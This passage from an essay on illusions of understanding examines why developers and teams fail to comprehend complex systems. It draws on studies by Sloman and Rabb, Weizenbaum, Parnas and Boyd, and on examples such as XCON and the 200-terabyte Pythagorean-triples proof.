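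The illusion's most hopeful application has failed to replicate. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work with 306, 405 and 343 participants. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), they reported that people again admitted to understanding less but did not become more moderate. FORRT's replication record, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists a second failure from 2023. An engineer who finds she can't explain a design may well keep defending it.

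### Borrowing a sense of understanding

Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether knowing that other people understand something affects how well people think they understand it themselves. For *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), they invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and described them without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives participants' average ratings of their own understanding, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

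| Experiment | Participants | Scientists understand it | Scientists do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | 1.90 |

In another condition of the second experiment, scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept their explanation secret. The average rating was 1.77, and Sloman and Rabb concluded that the effect disappears when people have no access to the explanation. In the third experiment, with 244 people, they ruled out the possibility that participants were rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand or felt pressured to claim they understood it. In the fourth, they shortened the descriptions and reminded people that a description is not an explanation, and the effect remained. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China too.

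Sloman and Rabb take this to show that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. That is a strong conclusion to draw from differences of 0.2 to 0.6 points near the bottom of the scale, where most participants were saying that they hardly understood the phenomenon. A milder interpretation is that people count an explanation they could look up as partly theirs. The secrecy result fits this interpretation, though in this paper it comes from a single experiment with a difference of 0.16. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

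### When everyone assumes that someone else understands

Relying on other people's understanding is often reasonable. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that scientists' own understanding may be almost as patchy as that of laypeople, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. Engineers routinely do the same. A reader's comment under Lorin Hochstein's essay *Nobody knows how the whole system works* describes a team that began work on a digital telephone switch in 1977. The programmers had hoped to design it from the principles of computer science, but they did not know the odd ways that a century of older equipment used signals. Throughout the day, they went to a veteran engineer's office to ask how one device would respond to a given signal from another, and he answered after some thought or a look in his binders.

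The programmers could rely on George because he was down the corridor and knew the answers. The three engineers in the billing office rely on one another without checking whether any of them knows the answers. If asked whether the team understood the program, all three might say yes, because each assumes that a colleague understands whatever they don't. Each would be right that the others understand their own parts, but wrong to infer that anyone understands how the parts fit together.

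Sloman and Rabb studied strangers reading about scientists, so their results do not show how often this happens in teams. Their secrecy condition does suggest a danger, however. If people feel they understand more when an explanation seems available, the feeling may persist after the colleague who had the explanation has left, as long as nobody has tried to ask for it. A manager can check by asking each engineer to name someone who understands the part she doesn't, then asking that person the same question. If the answers go in a circle, or lead to someone who has left, the team only believes it understands the program.

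### Asking until the answer is "I don't know"

Bucciarelli gave himself a similar test with questions about his telephone. They went from the handset to the whole network and ended with "Does anyone know how their telephone works?" According to Newberry, Bucciarelli decided that he understood the telephone well in some respects, less well in others, and hardly at all in the rest. Like the people who had to explain a zipper, he became less confident as the questions became more specific. His answer is more useful to a colleague than a single rating would be, because it shows which questions to take elsewhere.

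Job interviewers can use the same method. Software companies sometimes ask candidates what happens when a person types a web address into a browser and presses enter. A candidate might describe how the browser looks up the address and requests the page. The interviewer can then ask how the operating system registers the key press, how the laptop's Wi-Fi encodes the request in radio waves, or how transistors carry out the logic. Hochstein recalls that Brendan Gregg, a former colleague at Netflix, kept asking deeper questions about a candidate's own area until the candidate ran out of answers. Gregg wanted to see where that happened, and whether the candidate would admit not knowing or bluff.

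A candidate who admits that she does not know an answer gives the interviewer a reason to trust her earlier answers, though the admission does not show that she understands anything. The method is limited because candidates have a strong motive to bluff in an interview, which they may not have at work, and an interviewer can recognise a good bluff only if he knows the subject himself. Engineers may also be modest about technology in general and still overconfident about a particular system. When Newberry surveyed his third-year design students, most said they knew only a small fraction of modern technology, but he did not ask them to explain a device.

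### Understanding and explaining in one table

Understanding a system and being able to explain it can occur in any combination. Here are the four possibilities for the billing program.

| | Can explain it | Cannot explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands it** | An engineer traces the double charge to its three causes and warns that a restart after a crash could produce another. | The veteran operator checks what has reached the payment service before she restarts the job, but can only say that it "goes funny". |
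| **Does not understand it** | A manager gives auditors a clear account from an old design document, in which the payment service rejects any second charge on the same day. | A new employee knows which button restarts the job, but not what the job does. |

An auditor can't reliably judge how well someone understands a program by how well that person explains it. A manager who understands the program less well than an engineer may sound as good or better, because his account has no awkward exceptions. An operator whose knowledge is tacit may sound no better than a new employee.

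How much an explanation should change the auditor's mind depends on how much more often people who understand a program can explain it than people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of those who understand it can give an account that satisfies him, and that 50 percent of those who don't can too, by repeating what they have read. If he starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a person understands the program, a satisfying account should raise that chance to 80/(80 + 50), or about 62 percent, and an unsatisfying one should lower it to 20/(20 + 50), or about 29 percent. Neither figure would justify letting her change the program unsupervised or taking her off the job. The same caution applies to a language model's fluent account of its own workings.

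He can learn more by asking a question whose answer isn't in any document, such as what will happen if the job crashes just after sending its batch and someone restarts it. Suppose that 70 percent of the people who understand the program get this right, but only 5 percent of the others. A correct answer raises his estimate to about 93 percent. A wrong answer lowers it only to 24 percent, because people who understand a program still make mistakes about it. To know which answer is correct, he may have to ask someone to crash the job on a test system and restart it.

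## When developers cannot understand what they have built

Suppose the auditor asks everyone who works on the billing program what will happen if the job crashes and restarts, and they cannot work it out, even together. He has found a comprehension failure. To describe it precisely, he has to say who does not understand the program, for what purpose, and when.

He should also say how hard the team has tried. Developers may be unable to predict what the program will do, trace a fault to its cause, or change one thing without breaking another. This failure is more serious if they have studied the code for as long as they can than if they have neglected to read it.

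### Programs patched by many hands

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described many of the large programs that the government and the military relied on, including the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". Teams put such systems together over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left or turned to other work. Weizenbaum wrote that by then no single person or small team could understand their inner workings.

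Weizenbaum (1975) later explained how a program gets into this state. When part of it fails unexpectedly, a programmer changes that part until the visible trouble disappears. He has no general theory of the whole program, so he can discover how its parts affect one another only "piecemeal and by experiment". Each repair may break something else, which then needs repair too. Weizenbaum was describing a lone programmer obsessed with his own creation, so a program can become a patchwork even when only one person works on it. But a changing team makes the problem worse, because newcomers don't know what the old patches were for.

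Weizenbaum expected that people would act on decisions that followed rules nobody knew explicitly, and that these rules would become "immune to change" because any substantial change would probably stop the program from working. He thought some operating systems had already reached this stage, since nobody liked them but too many people depended on them to give them up.

He offered no measurements, and military secrecy made his most alarming examples hard to check. "Immune" was also too strong, since IBM kept revising its 1960s operating system for decades. He referred to a "small team", which leaves open whether a large one could have understood these programs.

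### Incomprehensible to whom, and for what

Ronni Lynne Rosenberg wrote her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), under Weizenbaum. She argued that whether people can understand a system depends on the context in which they encounter it and the criteria by which they judge it, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system alone. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffle the analysts who have to modify it.

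Rosenberg also argued that large systems need not be incomprehensible. Her main example was MACSYMA, a very large program for algebra and calculus. She thought people could understand it without knowing its code in detail, because it rested on a well-defined mathematical theory. They would first have to understand the theory and then check, for example with difficult test cases, that the program implemented it correctly.

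For example, if a user asks for the integral of *x* cos *x* and the program returns *x* sin *x* + cos *x*, she can check the answer by differentiating it, which should give *x* cos *x*. Weizenbaum had made the same point about Mathlab, another mathematical program, and Dendral, which drew on theories of chemistry. Unless the program has a bug, anyone who rejects one of Mathlab's results has to disagree with a specific mathematical theory, whereas a user of a patchwork has no such theory to consult.

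However, a programmer who has to repair MACSYMA needs more than calculus, because with calculus alone she can tell that an answer is wrong but not which of many routines produced it. Rosenberg admitted that the code implementing a good theory may be largely incomprehensible, so that changing it could make the system less reliable. By Rosenberg's own standard, then, MACSYMA might be comprehensible to a mathematician who uses it but not to a programmer who has to repair it.

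Programmers can also understand every line of a banking system without knowing whether its rules make sense for a bank. When designers began to computerise Bank of America in the late 1960s, they found that no set of rules completely governed banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, case by case, and the designers had to replace this practice with rules. Rosenberg thought this kind of incomprehensibility was especially hard to detect, because the program does exactly what its specification requires.

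### What nobody knows and what nobody could know

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) drew a distinction that helps separate temporary from permanent ignorance. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. He calls it *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all.

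The billing program was opaque to the team on the night of the double charge, but not essentially opaque, because an engineer could have read the rule about identifiers. A weather simulation is essentially opaque because it has too many steps for people to check. If a computer carries out a billion steps a second, a person checking one step a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to check one second of its work. A thousand people could do it in 12 days, but they would need about 2,700 years to check a simulation that ran for a whole day. Humphreys concludes that no human or group of humans can reproduce or understand such a process in practice.

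However, essential opacity depends on the method as well as the person. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time. Nobody would want to check all the additions, but the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so anyone can work out that the answer should be 500,000,500,000 without checking them. Humphreys accepts that an exact solution to a simulation's equations would remove the simulation's opacity in a similar way.

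San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is a matter of degree. The same process may be more opaque to a beginner than to an expert, and scientists may be able to replace it with a less opaque one. But if a process is essentially opaque to someone, study can reduce the opacity but not eliminate it.

Opacity differs from a failure to understand. A person who knows the formula for a sum understands why it comes out as it does without following the additions. Someone could also know every step and understand very little. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. When developers complain that they can't follow every step of a program, a useful question is whether what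 they want to know depends on those steps.

### Four causes

Size is the most obvious reason developers fail to understand a program. At a line a second, one person would take almost 32 years to read the billion lines of code that Langdon mentioned. Size alone is a fairly harmless problem, because several people can divide the reading, as they could with a telephone directory. A program is harder to divide because a line in one part can change the effect of a line in another.

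A program's parts are easier to understand than the interactions between them. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* that a program's complexity increases faster than its size. He noted that it is difficult to list all the states a program can be in, let alone understand them. A program with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion possible combinations, too many for a developer to test, even though she can read the list of settings in a minute.

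A program is also harder to understand when it has been developed piecemeal. Rosenberg observed that programmers who track down a difficult fault often learn something that would have made them organise the program differently. By then, reorganising it would take too much work, and may seem tedious after the excitement of finding the fault, so they add a patch. The next programmer sees an odd exception in the code and can't tell whether anything still depends on it. Rosenberg quotes Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who said that someone working on such a program loses track of its internal details and "begins to hope instead of know".

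Finally, a program may have no theory, meaning no account shorter than the program itself from which anyone could work out what it will do. A long history and a lack of theory often go together, but either can occur alone. Maintainers can preserve the design of an old program by reorganising the code as they learn, and one person can write a new program without a theory in a week by adjusting numbers until the results look right. Developers of neural networks leave most of the adjusting to a training procedure, which raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

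These causes need different remedies. More readers help when a system is too large for one person to read, and good records help when its history is hard to recover. Neither helps much if the parts interact in too many ways or if there is no theory to write down.

### Studying one part at a time

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained how people can understand complex systems. He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily infer what the whole will do. He observed that such systems often consist of subsystems with subsystems of their own, as a body consists of organs and organs consist of tissues.

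Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He gave the example of a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Someone studying one room can ignore the others over a few minutes, but over a day she has to account for their average temperatures.

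Limiting how many modules, or separately written parts, interact can help programmers by leaving them fewer interactions to understand. A program with *n* modules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so with 60 modules there are 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs that might interact. If each module interacts with only three others, there are 60 × 3/2 = 90 interactions, dividing by two because each interaction involves two modules. Doubling the program to 120 modules raises the number of possible pairs to 7,140, but if each module still interacts with only three others, the number of actual interactions rises only to 180.

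The difficulty goes beyond the 90 pairs. The double charge depended on three parts at once, and 60 modules can form 34,220 groups of three. A change to one module may also affect its three neighbours, then their neighbours, and within four steps as many as 45 of the other 59 modules. Limiting the number of connections helps only if something also keeps changes from spreading through them.

David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to do this, which he called information hiding. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he described a small program that makes an index from lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then lists all the versions in alphabetical order. He thought most programmers would give each step its own module: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting the results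 and printing them. All these modules would depend on how the computer stored the text.

Parnas preferred each module to hide from the others a design decision that was likely to change. For example, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get a particular character, so their code doesn't depend on where or how it keeps that character. He compared the two designs by asking which modules a programmer would have to alter if a decision changed.

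| Decision that changes | Modules divided by step | Modules divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Text storage only |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Text storage only |
| Making an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, ordering and printing | Shifting only |
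| Putting the whole list in order at the start | At least ordering and printing | Ordering only |

Parnas wrote that the program divided by steps could be understood only as a whole, because the printing module used tables that made sense only to someone who knew how the other modules worked. He thought his own design avoided this problem, but called that his "subjective judgment" and did not test it on readers. The example is also so small that he estimated a good programmer could write it in a week or two.

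Still, Parnas observed that the two versions might be identical once translated into the form the computer runs. Developers could then understand one far better than the other, although the machine would behave in exactly the same way. How well a team understands a program thus depends partly on the form in which they read it, which matters for any claim that a machine is incomprehensible.

A design that lets developers study each part alone also gives them fewer reasons to discover the rare cases in which they shouldn't. In the billing example, the method of recognising duplicates is hidden inside the payment service. The billing engineer can safely ignore it for 364 nights of the year, when the interaction is weak, but on the night the clocks go back it determines whether subscribers pay twice.

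### XCON, a program made of readable rules

In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, began using a program to check its customers' orders. Someone ordering a VAX computer had to choose among many processors, disks, cables and cabinets, and it was easy to leave out a part or order two that did not fit together. The program added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had created it under the name R1, and DEC called it XCON.

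XCON consisted of rules, each with some conditions and an action. For example, a rule might have the program put an unused power supply in a cabinet that had none, provided it fit. An engineer could read any one rule and see what it was for. *R1 Revisited* (Judith Bachant and McDermott, 1984) describes how the program grew from fewer than 800 rules to about 3,300 in four years. By 1987 it had 6,200. Elliot Soloway, Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year. They found the program's performance satisfactory but said that it was becoming harder to change.

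The difficulty came from how the rules interacted. At each step, the computer found all the rules whose conditions were satisfied and chose one, regardless of the order in which programmers had written them. It gave preference to rules that matched recent information or had more specific conditions. A new rule could therefore run before an old one in a situation that the old rule's author had never considered, even if neither rule mentioned the other. The 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs. Most pairs did not interact, but an engineer could not identify those that did by reading a single rule.

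DEC responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, which made the order of the work explicit. Programmers had to assign rules to stages, such as proposing actions, rejecting unsuitable ones, choosing among the rest and carrying out the choice. This gave engineers a theory of how the program reached its decisions, so they no longer had to reconstruct one from thousands of rules.

XCON's maintainers understood it well enough to change about 3,100 rules a year, roughly a dozen every working day, while the program kept doing useful work. But XCON shows the limits of Welsh's argument that a person can always read a program's source code, because its developers could read every rule and still have trouble predicting what a new one would do.

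### An explanation too long to read

XCON's developers lacked a good explanation of how the rules interacted. In other cases a complete explanation exists, but nobody can grasp it. Writers disagree about what to call such cases.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls a decision by an intelligent system unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. The two definitions describe almost the same situation, first from the explainer's point of view and then from the listener's. In either case, people may be able to follow a simplified explanation, but it will be less accurate.

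In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher separate explanation from understanding more sharply. They argue that making something more complex does not make it less explainable. An explanation consists of the thing to be explained, whatever explains it, and the right relation between the two. If a short chain of causes can explain an event, a chain with a million links can too. The longer chain is harder to understand, but they attribute this to people's limits, not to a defect in the explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

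They and Yampolskiy could agree about what people can follow in a given case, but they differ over whether "explainable" should mean that a person could follow the explanation. Distinguishing explanation from understanding is more useful for finding out what has gone wrong. If an explanation exists but the developers can't understand it even by working together, they still have a comprehension failure.

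A theorem about coloured numbers is a good test of both views. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for determining whether someone can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the answer is no. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* shows that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured in this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are 2<sup>7825</sup> ways to colour the longer list, a number with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one. The researchers divided the problem into about a million cases, and a program ruled out each case by deriving a contradiction.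 This took about two days on a computer with 800 processor cores.

The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. If each byte were a letter, a person reading 25 letters a second would need about 250,000 years to read it. Sharing the work would not help much. If 250,000 readers each spent a year on one piece, each would learn only that a certain group of colourings fails. The classification of finite simple groups is also a very long proof, but human specialists wrote it and could divide it among themselves.

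Heule and his colleagues nevertheless understand why they should believe the theorem. They know why the million cases cover every possible colouring, and a separate program checked the steps. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the result with a checker that had been proved correct. Like a user of MACSYMA, a mathematician can rely on a theory of the method without reading everything the computer did.

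Only part of the reason the colouring fails at 7,825 is easy to see. Exactly seven Pythagorean triples among the numbers up to 7,825 contain 7,825 itself. One of them also contains 625 and 7,800, and another contains 5,180 and 5,865. If 625 and 7,800 are both red, 7,825 can't be red, and if 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, it can't be blue. For the theorem to be true, every successful colouring of the smaller numbers must make the other two numbers in one of the seven triples both red and those in another both blue. The proof establishes this by eliminating every alternative, but it gives no general reason that a person could remember or use on a similar problem.

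It is unclear whether the theorem is incomprehensible by Yampolskiy's definitions. Nobody can completely understand the 200-terabyte proof, but a theorem is incomprehensible in his sense only if nobody can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it, including those not yet found. Heule and his colleagues did not show that a short proof is impossible, so someone might discover one, just as someone discovered a formula for adding up the first *n* numbers.

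Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher can say that the proof explains the theorem despite its length, but only if a short proof of the same kind would be an explanation. Suppose there were only four possible colourings, and a mathematician showed that each contained a triple of one colour. A reader could follow this in a minute and still wonder whether the result had a deeper reason or was a coincidence. Many philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that show *that* something is true from proofs that also show *why*. If proofs by elimination often show only that a theorem is true, length is only part of what makes the 200-terabyte proof unsatisfying. It also lacks the kind of unifying idea that a theory gives to a large program.

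### Is every system understandable at some level?

Many engineers would object that this makes too much of a system's size. *Computers can be understood*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, argues that a programmer can understand every layer of a modern computer system, from the transistors up to the web page, to some level of abstraction, and any particular layer as deeply as she needs to, though nobody will ever know every detail. Each layer mostly follows fixed rules, so a determined programmer can work out how it behaves by reading its code or documentation, or by experimenting on it. The post describes engineers at Oracle who aimed to find the cause of every crash in an operating system from a single report.

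Weizenbaum accepted much of this. In a passage of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his grandchild Natalie quotes in a blog post, he wrote that understanding something "always means understanding it at a certain level". People who make change use arithmetic without knowing the axioms behind it. He thought nobody has an ultimate understanding of anything in practical affairs, so the lack of one can't be what is wrong with a patchwork.

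The objection is right that developers can understand a system without knowing every detail. It also gives a good reason to keep looking when a colleague calls a program a mystery. But a comprehension failure is a failure to understand a program well enough for a particular purpose, and understanding it at some level may not be enough. Everyone in the billing office understands that the program charges subscribers once a night, but this can't explain the double charge because, at that level of abstraction, a double charge is impossible.

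A programmer can't always find what she needs by studying one layer at a time. Made of Bugs acknowledges that the trickiest faults often involve several layers, and that finding them may require someone who can move between those layers. A higher-level description is useful only if the details it leaves out don't matter to the question. In MACSYMA, a user can usually ignore the code because the mathematics determines what the answer should be. In a patchwork program, any detail might matter, so a short description may leave out one that the programmer needs.

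Time also limits what developers can understand. *Computers can be understood* describes its author's attempt to set up a small web service on Amazon's cloud while insisting on understanding every component involved. Following a tutorial would probably have taken about half an hour. He ended up with 30 pages of documentation open and a service that returned only errors, and eventually gave up. He still believes he would have understood it with more time and patience, and he may well be right. But half of XCON's rules would change within a year, so some of what its developers learned would soon be out of date.

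Weizenbaum quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but might not do so until long after it has finished its task. If the clocks go back in two months and the billing team needs three to work out what will happen when they do, the company will charge its subscribers twice before anyone understands why.

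## Can a team understand what none of its members does?

Several people can often work out how a system behaves sooner than one person could, as long as somebody combines their findings. Some philosophers think a team can understand something even if nobody combines the findings and no member understands it. They often use a ship's crew as an example.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a Navy ship, which he called the USS Palau, that lost steam power while entering San Diego harbour. The crew could not stop it by reversing the propeller and had trouble steering, yet they brought it safely to anchor. Hutchins concluded that no one on the bridge could have done this alone. Boyd quotes this conclusion in *Group Understanding* and suggests that the simplest explanation may be that the crew as a whole had the knowledge the task required. People usually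 need knowledge to succeed at a complicated task, and no member of the crew had all the knowledge needed for this one.

The breakdown also disabled the gyrocompass, which made it harder to find the ship's position. Sailors do this by sighting landmarks and drawing a line on the chart in the direction of each. Without the gyrocompass, the team could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get the landmark's true direction, they had to add that angle, the ship's magnetic compass heading and two corrections for the compass's errors. If the angle was 40 degrees, the heading 275 and the corrections 3 and 14, the landmark lay at 332 degrees. At first the men added the numbers in varying orders and got in one another's way. After many attempts they settled into an efficient division of the work. Hutchins found that they had not planned most of it, and that each man had adjusted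 to what the others were doing.

The team thus arrived at a good arrangement before anyone had thought of it. But the men knew how to do the sum, and were unaware only of how they were sharing it. A whole city can also arrive at a good arrangement that nobody planned. In *Science beyond individual understanding*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2008) tells of a Russian official who visited Britain after the fall of the Soviet Union and asked who was in charge of London's bread supply. Nobody was in charge, and the bread arrived because farmers, bakers and shoppers responded to prices. Few people would conclude that London understands its bread supply, so a group's success at something no individual could do alone is weak evidence that the group understands it.

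### Discoveries too large for one person

Nielsen wrote mainly about science. When Edwin Hubble discovered in the 1920s that the universe is expanding, he relied on an advanced telescope, instruments for analysing light, and Einstein's theory of relativity, all of which one dedicated person could master. Nielsen predicted that if physicists found the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, no one person would be able to master everything the discovery relied on. Physicists announced the discovery in 2012, and a joint paper on the particle's mass three years later had 5,154 authors.

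Many physicists understand what the Higgs particle is, but Nielsen meant that no one could understand the whole justification for its discovery, which depends on particle theory, the engineering of the accelerator and its detectors, and complex statistical methods. He set aside rote detail, so he did not count the human genome as beyond individual understanding. Nobody has memorised it, but some people understand all the techniques that biologists used to read it. The LHC is different because it combines more deep ideas than one person can master.

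His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians call the Enormous Theorem. A group here is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers cannot be factored into smaller numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof between 1955 and 1983, in roughly 500 articles. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the proof ran to some 15,000 pages, though some people put it closer to 10,000.

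In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, mistakenly believed that a colleague had dealt with one class of groups, and so he announced that the proof was complete. Two other mathematicians closed the gap in 2004 with a supplement of about 1,300 pages. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat trust and consensus as important parts of the theorem's history, and the gap shows that such trust can be misplaced. For some twenty years, outsiders could believe that the specialists together had a complete justification when they did not.

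Four specialists wrote a 350-page overview of the proof, and *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of mathematicians who were part way through producing a new version. These people can explain how the main parts of the proof depend on one another, but they rely on colleagues for many details. Whether any individual understands the proof therefore depends on how much detail understanding requires.

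A computer can check a proof this long if someone translates it into a language such as Lean. A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean's users, thought the proof of the classification was so long that it was hopeless to ask people to translate it. The contributor still thought it a good challenge for AI, because its arguments need less advanced machinery than some shorter proofs do.

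A check of this kind answers Nielsen's worry about how anyone can know that such a large result is right. As with the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers, a mathematician who understands why the method is reliable has a good reason to believe a checked theorem, without reading every step or trusting 100 colleagues. But she can't learn from the check why there are 26 exceptions and not 25, because the software verifies a brilliant idea in the same way as a routine calculation. She can use a checked proof to find out which results a step depends on, or what fails if she removes an assumption. This may help her understand the theorem better, though she still has to do the work of understanding it herself.

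### Counting the members who understand

On the summative account, a group understands why something is so if all or most of its members do. The crew of the Palau would then understand only what most of the sailors understood. Boyd doubts that this adds much to the view that groups understand things only in a metaphorical sense, and raises two objections to the summative account.

Boyd's first case concerns two historians who disagree about why the Roman Empire fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions, and Tamika blames government corruption. In Boyd's story, either cause would have been enough, so both historians are partly right and each understands the fall to some degree. The summative account implies that the pair understands it too. But the pair can't give a consistent explanation, and someone who asked them for one would probably come away confused. Boyd concludes that the pair does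 not understand the fall, even though both its members do.

A defender of the summative account can reasonably answer that Celine and Tamika don't understand the same thing. If the account required most members to accept the same explanation, it would lead to Boyd's conclusion about this pair. A student might also learn more from the two historians than Boyd expects. If the student believed each historian only about the cause she accepts, the student would understand the fall better than either of them.

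Boyd also objects that there may be more than one sensible way to count. The original example uses letters, but it works equally well with a car that makes an odd noise because its brakes are worn and its wheels are out of line. Three mechanics, A, B and C, all hear the noise but have different beliefs about it.

| | Brakes are worn | Wheels are out of line | Brakes contribute to the noise | Wheels contribute to the noise | Both contribute |
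|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the mechanics vote on the whole explanation, they reject it by two to one, because only C believes that both faults contribute. If they vote on its parts, they accept every part by two to one, and the whole explanation follows from the parts. Boyd finds both methods plausible, so a defender of the summative account has to give a reason for preferring one.

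The choice matters in practice if the mechanics actually vote. Voting on each part of the explanation would lead them to repair both the brakes and the wheels, which would stop the noise, while voting on the whole explanation would leave them without an agreed diagnosis. But if a philosopher is only adding up their beliefs from outside, the choice of method doesn't affect the repair.

C understands the noise in this example, but nobody would if there were three causes and each mechanic denied a different one. The group would accept each cause by two votes to one, and so adopt a correct explanation that all three members think is wrong. If they followed the vote, they would make the right repairs. That seems to be more a success of the voting procedure than a case of understanding, since none of them could use the explanation on another car without first coming to believe it.

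### Grasping a rope together

Boyd prefers a non-summative account, on which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. The main difficulty is that understanding includes grasping how reasons bear on what they explain, and it is hard to see how a group could grasp this if no member does. Belief is easier to ascribe to a group. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something if its members jointly commit to accepting it. A committee can commit to an explanation in the same way, but that won't enable it to apply the explanation to a new case.

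Boyd's answer begins with a rope. A man has fallen into a river, and a friend on the bank throws him a line. The current is too strong for her to hold him, so three more people take hold, and together they pull him out. None of them could have managed the rope alone, but the four of them could. Boyd suggests that a group can grasp an explanation in a similar way, if it meets two conditions:

- The group represents the thing to be explained and the reasons for it.
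- The members rely on one another. Each recognises that she is contributing to the goal of understanding it and could not reach that goal alone.

The reliance has to be mutual. If the friend on the bank were a bodybuilder who needed no help, and the others held on for show, only the bodybuilder would have a grasp of the rope. Members of a large laboratory do not have to rely directly on everyone else, as long as they rely on their own team and the teams rely on one another.

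Boyd then compares two garages. At Dependable Autobody, each car passes from one specialist to the next, and the specialists know and trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, equally good specialists distrust one another, look at cars in no particular order and repeat one another's checks. Both garages usually fix the cars, but Dysfunctional takes much longer. Boyd thinks that if a car's brakes and alignment together caused a noise, Dependable could find the cause, explain it to the owner and warn of similar problems, whereas Dysfunctional could only get rid of the noise.

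But reliance does not seem to be enough for grasping. Suppose the brake specialist at Dependable has found worn brakes and the alignment specialist has found crooked wheels. Each has written this down, trusts the other, and knows that neither could diagnose the car alone. Both of Boyd's conditions appear to be met, even if nobody has yet put the two findings together. In that case, no one at the garage can tell the owner whether the noise will return when the new brakes wear out. The three engineers in the billing office also relied on one another, and that didn't help them predict the double charge.

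Boyd could add that the group must represent how the two faults combine to cause the noise. But a specialist who represented this would probably understand the noise himself. If no specialist represented it, Boyd would still have to explain how the group could, which is the original problem.

Besides reliance, Boyd's garages differ in how much the mechanics talk. Boyd says that communication would let the mechanics at Dependable find a problem that lies between two specialties. Trust may encourage people to share what they know, but it can also make them less likely to ask questions. The suspicious mechanics at Dysfunctional may catch mistakes that those at Dependable miss.

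Successful repairs don't show that a garage understands a fault either. Each specialist at Dependable repairs whatever is wrong with his own part of the car, so the noise can stop without anyone, or the garage as a whole, knowing why it started.

### Who has the understanding?

Someone might agree that a group can produce understanding but deny that the group has it. For example, a person who consults several scientists about a difficult question may come to understand the answer, although each scientist supplied only part of it. In that case the understanding belongs to the person who asked.

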